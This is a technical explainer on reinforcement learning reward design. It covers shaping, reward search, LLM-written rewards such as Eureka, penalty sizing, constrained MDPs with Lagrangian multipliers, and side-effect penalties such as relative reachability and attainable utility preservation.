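Potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with different value estimates, as Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Compare two Q-learning agents. One starts with every entry at 0 and receives the shaping reward. The other receives only the original reward, but its entries for each state s start at Φ(s). After a step from s to s′, the shaped agent's TD error is

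R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a) − Q(s, A)

The other agent's entries are larger by the potential of their state, so its TD error is

R + γ maxₐ (Q(s′, a) + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, A) + Φ(s))

The two expressions are equal, so both agents change the entry by the same amount and the difference between their tables stays the same. An ε-greedy agent compares only entries within one state, so both agents also behave the same way.

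This equivalence fits Sutton and Barto's advice to leave the reward unchanged and instead give the agent an initial guess at the value function, though they warn that this may not speed up learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) tested shaping on a humanoid robot and found that learning was only slightly faster with potential-based rewards than with ordinary shaping rewards. However, the results were much less sensitive to the size of the shaping terms, which can save a designer some tuning.

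The psychologist B. F. Skinner used "shaping" for a different technique. To train an animal, he first rewarded anything that slightly resembled the behaviour he wanted, then demanded closer and closer matches. Sutton and Barto recommend this for artificial agents too. The designer starts with a reward that the agent can earn with its current behaviour and gradually changes that reward into the intended one. The designer can also make the task easier at first, for example by starting a maze robot next to the exit and moving the start further back as the robot improves.

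Ng's shaping reward stays in place throughout training, so it needs a special form to be harmless. The trainer later withdraws Skinner's early rewards, so they can favour policies that would be bad in the final task, provided the agent still explores enough to give up habits that are no longer rewarded.

### When a different goal works better

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked whether a designer should always give the agent the designer's own goal. They searched through thousands of reward functions to find the one whose agents scored highest on a separate measure they called fitness.

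The agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid, divided by walls into four rooms with gaps between them. Food and water were in different corners, and their locations changed from one simulated lifetime to the next. The agent gained one point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry. Eating satisfied its hunger for only one step, and it could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, it became thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Drinking earned no fitness by itself.

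Each agent learned by ε-greedy Q-learning with γ = 0.99 over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards, each with one value for every combination of hunger and thirst, and chose the best step size and exploration rate for each reward. This was the best one:

| State | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
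| thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| neither | 1 | 0.5 |

A reward like the fitness measure, positive when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise, did very poorly. Many rewards did better than the best reward based only on hunger, and all of them gave a hungry agent less reward when it was also thirsty. The best difference between the thirsty and non-thirsty cases was 0.04, and only a narrow range of differences helped. When the difference was too large, the agent kept drinking and ate too little.

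An agent rewarded only for eating has to discover by chance the sequence of drinking, walking to the food and eating. TD updates then have to pass the value of eating back to the water step by step. A small penalty for thirst gives the agent an immediate reason to drink. Singh and colleagues suggest that the simplest reward, for eating alone, also did so badly because it is never negative, so untried actions never look better than tried ones and the agent explores less.

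In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. In one version, no food appeared until halfway through a lifetime of 20,000 steps, so the agent could not earn any fitness before then. Out of 54,000 rewards, the best gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. This made opening boxes worthwhile even when they were empty. By the time food appeared, agents with this reward had already learned to open boxes and could start eating straight away, while agents with the best reward based only on hunger still had to learn to open them.

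These results depend on the agents' limits. If an agent could find the optimal policy for any reward, no reward would beat the designer's own measure. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-designed reward can compensate for an agent's limitations. Sutton and Barto compare this with evolution, which made animals enjoy certain tastes because animals cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) adds that an evolved reward should favour whatever helps in many environments, such as exploration, and leave details such as the location of food to learning.

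Searching for a reward requires a way to score how well an agent achieves the true goal, which the designer may be unable to write down. The reward that scores best may also suit only the kind of agent used in the search.

### How people choose rewards

Most designers find a reward by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had done so for their most recent reward. They then gave 30 people, nearly all students with experience of reinforcement learning, an hour to train an agent on a version of the hunger and thirst task. Each participant chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward value for each combination of hunger and thirst.

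The researchers checked each reward separately from the learning by using value iteration to find its best policy. They compared this policy's score with that of the best policy for a plain reward, which gave 1 whenever the agent was not hungry. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the participants' rewards passed this test. Only 47% also passed when food and water were in opposite corners, so over half of the rewards did not specify the task correctly.

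A common cause was that participants ranked the states from best to worst and gave each a matching number, without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because each step there earns 0.3, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step. About 83% of participants described ranking states like this, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. All but one participant added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn without them.

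Booth and colleagues also tested whether a reward that works for one learner works for another. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards, ranked the rewards by the agents' scores, and compared the rankings from different learner settings. They used a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, partly because γ is part of the goal. But changing only the step size gave a correlation of 0.11.

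Across 107 rewards and four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to an average total score of 232,055 with DDQN, a Q-network that uses double Q-learning, but 107 with A2C, an actor-critic method. The plain reward was the best of all the rewards for A2C and for PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. Sutton and Barto's advice therefore worked well for these two algorithms, although the similar reward in the 2009 experiment had done badly with simple Q-learning.

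Participants also tended to settle on rewards that did not transfer to other algorithms. Among the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is not necessarily a mistake, since they were trying to do well with their own algorithm. But someone who reuses a published reward with a new algorithm may get an unfair comparison. All of this evidence comes from one small gridworld.

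### Checking a reward against human preferences

Designers can also test a reward without training an agent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues ask a person to compare pairs of behaviours, then calculate which behaviour in each pair has the higher return under the proposed reward. Their *trajectory alignment coefficient* is the number of pairs on which the person's ranking matches the reward's, minus the number on which the rankings differ, divided by the total. The full formula also adjusts for ties. The coefficient ranges from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete disagreement.

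In their example, a car's return is 10 for a safe journey, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving policy that crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked, although most people would prefer to stay parked. The reward's ranking matches theirs on the other five of the six pairs of these four behaviours, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient as long as the behaviours in each pair have the same starting conditions.

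Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the hunger and thirst task. The practitioners picked the reward that produced better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. The "expert" preferences came from the task's score, so they may have been more reliable than a real person's would be.

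A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), gave 11 practitioners the harder problem of setting the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers supplied the preferences by watching 148 pairs of video clips. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change, and the other five saw only the returns. Agents trained on the first group's final rewards landed on the target in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the second group.

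The groups were very small, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. A group of five can have a mean of 20% and a standard error of 20 percentage points only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the others' almost never did. Even with the coefficient, participants changed the weights 44 times on average, so the researchers developed a method that learns the reward directly from preferences. A later section covers such reward models.

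### Rewards written by language models

A language model can take over the designer's trial and error. The best-known system, Eureka, appeared in 2023 and used GPT-4 to write several candidate rewards as code. It trained an agent on each one, summarised the results and prompted GPT-4 for improved versions. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed human-designed ones on 24 of 29 tasks. Eureka also produced a reward for spinning a pen in a simulated robot hand, a task at which manual reward design had failed.

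Eureka resembles the search that Singh and colleagues ran, but a language model proposes the candidates. It takes a lot of compute because, as *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) notes, each round requires many full training runs. The original experiments relied on existing measures of success for every task. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses a much smaller version of the method as a baseline. In that version, GPT-6 Astra writes two candidates in each of two rounds and also builds the measure of success.

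Newer systems give the language model better information. Eureka's summary contains only statistics such as the average and maximum of each part of the reward, while *RDA* (2026) describes a system that uses images of the agent's behaviour to work out what went wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a method for a racing game that uses no numerical measure of success during the search. One model describes pairs of video clips, another picks the better driver in each pair, and a person comments on the overall winner.

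Wang and colleagues studied how such rewards fail, mainly using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Two faults were common. Some rewards gave so much for intermediate steps that the agent could collect reward without finishing the task, and others were based on a misreading of the information available from the environment. In a task of crossing a gap in a field of lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time with the original sparse reward but only 38% of the time with rewards that the model wrote in a single attempt.

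Wang and colleagues then let the model revise its reward after short training runs, with automatic warnings about likely faults, such as an agent earning a high reward but seldom succeeding. On the 8 × 8 grid with the key and the door, agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes with a sparse reward and in 97.6% with revised rewards. On the lava task, revision raised success to 54%, still below the result with no added reward.

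Much of the benefit of revision may come from telling the language model about common faults in advance. When the prompts for single-attempt and revised rewards both contained full instructions and the same warnings, revision made no statistically significant difference in any of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks. Writing four separate rewards and keeping the best was also competitive with revision. On the 8 × 8 grid, success varied far more between rewards than between training runs with the same reward, so a designer would gain more by testing several rewards than by repeating training with one.

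### Inferring a reward from behaviour

If nobody can write down a good reward but an expert can perform the task, a designer can try to infer the reward from the expert's behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. An agent trained on the inferred reward might eventually do better than the expert, which is hard to do by copying the expert's actions. The method that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell explored in 2000 assumes that the designer knows how the environment behaves and which features the reward depends on, and it has to solve the whole task many times. *GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to write the inferred reward as code, which people can read and check.

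An expert's behaviour alone does not identify a single reward. If every state and action in a continuing task earns the same reward, every policy is optimal, so such a reward is consistent with anything the expert does. Positive scaling and potential-based shaping produce infinitely many other candidates, but these have the same optimal policies as the original, so an agent that optimises any of them will still behave as intended. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* therefore compares the uncertainty that the data leave about the reward with what the designer wants to use the reward for.

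Other kinds of uncertainty can cause problems when conditions change. Suppose the can-collecting robot searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low. This policy is optimal whether the penalty for a rescue is 3 or 300, so we cannot infer the penalty from the robot's behavior. If the charging station breaks and the penalty is 3, the robot's best choice on a low battery is to search, which gives the state a value of 11.25, compared with 10 for waiting from then on. If the penalty is 300, it should wait. Observing the robot both before and after the station breaks would rule out one of the two penalties, which is why combining data from several tasks makes the inferred reward less ambiguous.

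## What does a penalty do, and how large must it be?

A penalty is a negative reward that lowers an action's expected return but does not forbid the action. It is weighted by how likely the penalized event is and how far in the future it lies. The agent will risk the penalty whenever the other expected rewards outweigh it.

The can-collecting robot shows how to calculate the rescue penalty above which it should stop searching on a low battery. Searching in that state earns 2 with probability 0.6, or 1.2 on average, while recharging earns nothing. But a search that does not drain the battery leaves it low, and a low battery is worth about 1.695 less than a high one. After multiplying by the discount factor of 0.9 and the probability of 0.6, this difference lowers the value of searching by about 0.915. Searching is therefore ahead by 0.285 before the penalty is included. A rescue happens with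 probability 0.4, so the two actions are equally good when 0.4 times the penalty is 0.285, which gives a *break-even penalty* of about 0.71.

If the penalty is below 0.71, the best policy searches whenever the battery is low, and somebody has to rescue the robot about once every 7.5 steps. If it is above 0.71, the robot never needs a rescue under the best policy. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.7, or from 1 to 300, therefore doesn't change the best policy or how often the robot needs rescuing.

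The break-even penalty also depends on everything else in the problem:

| Situation | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|
| Original robot | 0.71 |
| Every can earns 2 instead of 1 | 1.42 |
| A search on a low battery drains it with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4 | 1.90 |
| The charging station is broken | 3.71 |

Doubling the reward for cans without changing the penalty effectively halves the penalty. The robot is also harder to deter from a safer gamble, because it incurs the penalty less often. Without the charging station, the robot can only gamble or wait, which is why a penalty of 3 no longer deterred it in the previous section's example.

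### Penalties that arrive late

Discounting can shrink a large but delayed penalty to almost nothing. A penalty of 100, discounted over 50 steps at γ = 0.9, counts for 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5. An agent would accept it in exchange for an immediate reward of 1. For the penalty to count for 100 now, the designer would have to set it at about 19,400. With γ = 0.99, the original penalty still counts for about 60.

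*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large a penalty must be to overcome such delays. In its model, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C on every step forever. Suppose that an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps, and that after a safe action the agent can always stay safe. At best, the unsafe action brings the largest possible reward, r_max, for H steps before the penalties begin. At worst, the safe action brings the smallest reward, r_min, forever. The safe action has the higher value even in this comparison if

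C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, C has to exceed about 1.9 when the danger is 10 steps away and about 193 when it is 50 steps away. A penalty that the agent receives only once would have to be ten times larger. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps, a C of about 0.65 is enough, so raising the discount factor can be more effective than raising the penalty. The result assumes that the outcomes of actions are deterministic. If an unsafe action leads to disaster only one time in a thousand, the penalty has to be larger still to compensate.

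### Step costs and early endings

A penalty on each step can also make a bad event attractive if that event ends the episode. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, a crash ends the episode with a reward of −10, and there is no discounting. An agent 50 steps from the goal gets a total of −50 by going there and −10 by crashing at once, so it does best to crash. The same is true anywhere more than ten steps from the goal.

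The designer can make the crash penalty larger than the total step penalty for the longest trip the agent might have to make. The designer can also let the episode continue after a crash, so that crashing does not let the agent avoid any step penalties, or could replace the step penalty with a discounted reward for arrival.

### Penalties that are too large

A small penalty may fail, but an enormous one can seriously hinder an agent that is still learning. The enormous penalty may do no harm once the agent knows the best policy.

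Suppose an agent must cross a narrow bridge to reach a goal worth 10. While exploring, it falls off on 5% of crossings, and the penalty for a fall is 1,000. Crossing then has an average return of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so an on-policy learner will avoid the bridge, as Sarsa avoided the cliff. It may never practise enough to find out that a careful agent can cross without falling. With a penalty of 100, the average return would be 4.5 even during training.

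Large penalties also disturb the value estimates. If most rewards are about 1, a penalty of 1,000 produces a TD error about a thousand times the usual size. In a neural network, the resulting update can also lower the estimates for safe states that look similar.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested several penalties in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, using a method called PPOSauté. The method includes the agent's remaining safety budget in the state and penalises the agent once that budget runs out. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 25, raising the penalty from 1 to 5 left the average cost at about 93. Raising it to 20 cut the cost to 12, but the reported reward fell from 34.6 to −11.2. Some of this fall is probably due to the penalty being counted in the reported reward, which was also negative in a task whose own rewards cannot be negative. The costs do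 not include the penalty, and they show the same pattern as the robot's rescues, with little effect over one range of penalties and a large effect over another.

### The smallest penalty that guarantees safety

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that makes an optimal policy as safe as possible whatever the other rewards are. They consider undiscounted tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state, and call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of an unsafe ending from every starting state. Their *minmax penalty* depends on three quantities:

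- the range of the task's rewards, from R_min to R_max
- the *diameter* D, which is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish
- the *controllability* C, which measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For any two policies, find the state where their probabilities of a safe ending differ most. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies.

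When this is larger than the penalty already implied by R_min, its size is

(R_max − R_min) × D / C

The numerator is an upper bound on the return an agent could gain by following the less safe policy. The penalty has to outweigh this gain even when the safer policy reduces the probability of an unsafe ending by only C. Longer tasks therefore need larger penalties, as do tasks in which the agent's choices have little effect on the danger. At C = 0 the formula gives no finite penalty.

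In their smallest example, an agent can enter an unsafe state in one step or reach the goal in two. Each step gives a reward of −1, and so does entering the unsafe state, so the best policy is to enter the unsafe state and save a step. Nothing is random, so C is 1. The diameter is 2 and the rewards range from −1 to 0, so the minmax penalty is 2. With any larger penalty, the best policy is to go to the goal.

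The formula gives a worst-case figure. On a grid of 200 cells without randomness, a fixed policy that finishes can visit each cell at most once. If each step gives a reward of −1, a crash penalty just above 200 is therefore always enough, but an agent 50 steps from the goal needs a penalty only slightly above 50. Nangue Tasse and colleagues go too far when they state that any penalty below the minmax value gives an unsafe policy for every set of task rewards. Suppose one action ends the episode safely with a reward of 1, another ends it unsafely, and rewards range from 0 to 1. The formula gives a penalty of 1, but the agent will choose the safe ending without any penalty.

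D and C are hard to calculate because they involve every policy. The agent instead tracks its highest and lowest value estimates and uses the difference between them as the penalty. This ignores C, though the estimates, and so the penalty, can grow each time the agent enters an unsafe state by accident. The method was tested on a gridworld with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice 25% of the time. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, small ones led to more deaths and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well.

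They also tested the learned penalty on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching any hazards. A collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. An ordinary policy gradient method and two methods with explicit cost limits all learned short, risky routes and collided often. The learned penalty greatly reduced collisions but also lowered the average return. The comparison partly reflects the choice of −1, which was evidently too small a penalty for a collision.

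The method applies only to unsafe states that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad. Its definition of safety is also stricter than most designers want, because an optimal policy under the minmax penalty will give up any amount of task reward for any reduction in risk. For example, a delivery robot might take an hour-long detour to avoid a tiny chance of a scratch.

*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) also argues for penalties instead of explicit constraints, partly because many algorithms already maximise a single reward. It combines penalties with entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping the policy random, and reports that the resulting policies handle disturbances better.

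### Setting a limit instead of a price

Designers often know how much of something they can tolerate but not what price would produce that amount. A *constrained MDP* lets them state the limit directly. Besides the reward, the environment returns a separate *cost* after each step. If J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

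where d is the limit. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, nothing else has a cost, and there is no discounting. The expected cost is then the probability of a crash, so a limit of 0.01 allows an average of one crash per 100 episodes. Once the policy is within the limit, reducing the cost further brings no benefit. A penalty, by contrast, rewards every further reduction at the same rate.

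The limit applies to the average cost per episode. With a limit of 1, a policy with a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 10 in the tenth is acceptable. If every episode has to stay within the limit, the designer needs a different kind of constraint.

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is to turn the limit back into a price. The *Lagrangian* method gives the cost a weight λ, called the *multiplier*, which cannot be negative, and scores each policy by

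L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising the score is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each unit of cost carries a penalty of λ. The method adjusts λ during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

where η is a step size. With η = 0.035, a limit of 25 and a current cost of 35, λ rises by 0.35. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint.

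This process can overshoot. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and starts to fall only after the cost drops below it. By then, the penalty may be much too large and the policy too cautious. As λ falls, the policy becomes too risky and the cycle repeats. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced these swings with a technique from control engineering. Their multiplier responds to the current excess and to how quickly the cost is changing, as well as to the accumulated excess. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a quadratic penalty to steady training when the multiplier varies from state to state.

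### A mixture that no fixed weight selects

Even a perfectly chosen multiplier may not identify the best policy. Suppose an agent can follow a fast policy, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, or a slow policy, with a reward of 4 and no cost. The expected cost must not exceed 1. If the agent follows the fast policy in a randomly chosen quarter of episodes, the expected cost is 0.25 × 4 = 1 and the expected reward is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5. This mix is the best policy, because using the fast policy more often would exceed the limit and using it less often would reduce the expected reward.

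Now replace the limit with a fixed weight λ on the cost:

| λ | Fast policy, 10 − 4λ | Slow policy | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | always fast |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4 | every mixture ties |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | always slow |

Below 1.5 the agent always chooses the fast policy and exceeds the limit. Above 1.5 it always chooses the slow one and gives up 1.5 in reward. At exactly 1.5 the right mixture ties with always going fast and always going slow for the highest weighted reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer it.

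The weight of 1.5 still gives the correct optimal reward. If we include the term for the limit, both policies score 10 − 1.5 × (4 − 1) = 4 − 1.5 × (0 − 1) = 5.5, which is the reward of the best mixture. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this score equals the optimal reward for constrained MDPs in general. The right multiplier therefore gives the highest achievable reward, but it may not give a policy that achieves it. Unlike an ordinary MDP, a constrained MDP may have no deterministic optimal policy. In that case, several policies must tie at the right multiplier.

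In their own example, an agent moves between three places and must spend at least a third of its time in each of the first two and as much as possible in the third. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each place solves the problem. No fixed weights lead to this solution, because under them the agent either neglects a place, stays in one forever or is indifferent between all policies. A later section covers whether such cases refute the reward hypothesis.

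### Adding the multiplier to the state

The multiplier updates can produce the right mixture over time, even though no single multiplier does. In the fast-and-slow example, suppose η is 0.1 and λ starts at 1.45. The fast policy is best, and its cost is 3 above the limit, so λ rises to 1.75. The slow policy is now best, and its cost is 1 below the limit, so λ falls to 1.65, 1.55 and then 1.45, where the fast policy is best again. The agent follows the fast policy a quarter of the time and the slow policy the rest, with an average cost of 1 and an average reward of 5.5.

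Keeping only the latest policy when training ends is a problem, because it will be either the fast policy or the slow one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore add λ to the state and train one policy to do well for every value of λ. After training, the agent keeps updating λ as it acts, and the policy switches between behaviours as λ changes. The multiplier records how far past costs have exceeded the limit or stayed below it.

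If the policy is the best one for every λ, and some policy satisfies the constraints by a margin, the long-run averages provably satisfy the constraints with probability 1. The average reward is also close to the best possible, and the gap shrinks in proportion to η. In a test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

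Continuing to train an ordinary Lagrangian agent after deployment would also produce the right average, but less smoothly, because the agent has to relearn its behaviour at every switch. In one run on the three-place problem, the multiplier passed the switching point after about 382,000 updates, but the policy did not change until about 390,000. Putting the multiplier in the state avoids this delay, since the policy has already learned both behaviours.

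*Saute RL* (2022) objects that it is unclear whether training would find a policy that satisfies the constraint with probability 1. The guarantee also covers only long-run averages. In the fast-and-slow example, every fourth run still incurs a cost of 4.

### How well the limits hold in practice

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared fixed and adjusted multipliers on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot problems with separate rewards and costs. They first trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10 to see how reward and cost changed with the multiplier. The best multiplier depended on both the task and the cost limit.

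Spoor and colleagues then tested three methods on every task with two limits, for 16 cases in all. The first used the fixed multiplier that had looked best for that limit, the second was the basic update rule, and the third was a version of Stooke and colleagues' rule. The average cost near the end of training exceeded the limit in seven cases with the fixed multiplier, four with the basic rule and seven with the third method. Many of these violations were small, such as 25.35 against a limit of 25, but the third method once reached 27.5 against a limit of 10. They tried only one setting for the third method and left out its response to changes in the cost, so this was not a full test of the idea. Results also varied widely between runs, and a method that met the limit on average could still exceed it in a particular run.

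Tomilin and colleagues compared methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, all with a cost limit of 25. One method, PPOCost, simply subtracted the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1. PPO-Lagrangian adjusted the weight during training. After 500 million steps, they stayed within the limit on this many tasks:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOCost | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
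| PPO-Lagrangian | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

A penalty weight of 1 was too high in some tasks and too low in others. On the easy level, PPOCost had an average cost of 1 in a task where a humanoid had to run without speeding, and 151 in one where a robot had to push a block past hazards. The researchers did not tune the weight for each task, so better fixed weights might have done well in many of them. Finding those weights would have taken a search like the one Spoor and colleagues carried out.

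PPO-Lagrangian often gave up a lot of reward to stay within the limit. In the hard version of a navigation task, it earned a reward of 7, while P3O, a method that raises its penalty gradually when the agent exceeds the limit, earned 56 and also stayed within the limit. In the hard version of a task where a six-legged robot had to walk on restricted legs, PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward, but a table that reports only whether the limit held would count this as a success.

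The final results also don't show how often methods exceeded the limit during training. In the easy version of the humanoid task, three of the four methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked exceeded it during training, although all four met it at the end. P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. In two of the navigation tasks, all four methods exceeded the limit noticeably, because an agent has to discover which actions count towards the limit before it can avoid them. The rule that Stooke and colleagues designed worked as intended here, and exceeded the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian wherever either method exceeded it. *SteinGate* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that Lagrangian agents stayed above the limit for long periods on Safety-Gymnasium.

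Violations matter less in a simulator than on a real robot, but agents can still break the limit badly after training. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested PPO-Lagrangian on a driving task after one or two million training steps. The cost exceeded the limit in 20.8% of test episodes, and it was more than four times the limit in 13.2% of all test episodes. Adding signals from a model that interprets images and text made no detectable difference.

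Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can, with high probability, keep the expected cost of every policy it tries within a set limit throughout learning. To do this, it must start with a policy known to be safe by some margin, such as a very cautious driving program, and know that policy's costs. It explores using optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. If the starting policy's costs are unknown, the agent can estimate them without breaking the limit. If it has no safe policy to start from, it may break the limit while it looks for one, but the total violation stays below a fixed bound however long it learns. These results apply to problems with a finite number of states and actions, and they limit the expected cost of each policy, so an individual episode can still exceed the limit.

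## How can value functions be used to penalise side effects?

Designers can only penalise events they have thought of. Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room as fast as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the reward depends only on the box, a robot following the best policy will break the vase. A penalty for broken vases would fix this, but the room also contains lamps, cables and perhaps a cat, and nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone. Researchers call such needless damage a *side effect*. The difficulty resembles the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A complete description of an action has to specify everything the action does not change.

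One proposal is to penalise change in general. Counting changes works badly, because moving a box then incurs the same penalty as wedging it permanently into a corner. A better measure is what the agent could still achieve afterwards. By this measure, breaking a vase is worse than moving a box, because the robot can usually put the box back but can no longer put flowers in the vase.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

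r − λ d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has reached, and s′ is the *baseline*, a state to compare it with. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and λ is the penalty weight. The weight has to separate side effects from necessary damage. An agent that makes an omelette must break eggs, so the penalty should be small enough for the omelette to be worth it but large enough to protect the vase.

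### Relative reachability

A simple choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the agent pays the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead consider every state the agent might want to reach. The *reachability* R(x; y) is the optimal value of state x when the only reward is 1 for arriving at y. If the quickest route takes N steps and nothing is random, it equals γᴺ, and it is 0 if there is no route. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all n states:

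d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Take a room with six cells, in which stepping onto the vase breaks it:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| start | vase | goal |
| empty | empty | empty |

We describe a state by the agent's position and the condition of the vase. The agent can be in five cells while the vase is whole and in six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. We set γ to 1 in the reachability formula, so that only the existence of a route matters, and use the result of staying put as the baseline. Stepping onto the vase makes the five states with a whole vase unreachable, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. Moving down to begin the detour incurs no penalty.

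Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the task has a discount factor of 0.9. The direct route takes two steps and is worth 0.9, while the detour takes four and is worth about 0.73. The penalty reduces the value of the direct route to 0.9 − 0.45λ, so the detour is better if λ is above 0.38. If a wall separates the goal from the cell below it, the only way to the goal is over the vase. The penalty for breaking the vase is then 4λ/11, because the agent could not have reached the goal with the vase whole anyway, and the agent still breaks it as long as λ is below about 2.5. With any weight between 0.38 and 2.5, the agent therefore breaks the vase only when there is no other way to the goal.

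If γ is also 0.9 in the reachability formula, the penalty is 0.37 for breaking the vase and 0.05 for the first step of the detour. Discounting adds a small penalty for ordinary movement because each step takes the agent further from some states.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change with rewards instead of states. The designer chooses n *auxiliary* rewards, which the agent does not try to collect. It only learns their optimal q-values, the returns it could expect if it did try. The penalty is the average change in these values between acting and doing nothing:

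penalty(s, a) = (1/n) Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Turner and colleagues call the method *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). In the 2019 version, they divide the penalty by the average of qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the size of the auxiliary rewards does not matter.

In the room with the vase, suppose one auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step that ends with the vase whole, and another pays 1 for every step that ends in the bottom right corner. With γ = 0.9, the values at the start are:

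| Action | Value for whole vase | Value for corner | Penalty | Penalty after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 10 | 7.29 | 0 | 0 |
| step onto the vase | 0 | 8.10 | 5.41 | 0.63 |
| move down | 10 | 8.10 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

The designer doesn't have to build the vase into the reward, because a random reward can also work. If the designer picks one of the 11 states at random and rewards the agent for reaching it, there is a 5 in 11 chance that the agent needs an unbroken vase to get there. Relative reachability is roughly AUP with one such reward for every state, except that it counts only losses.

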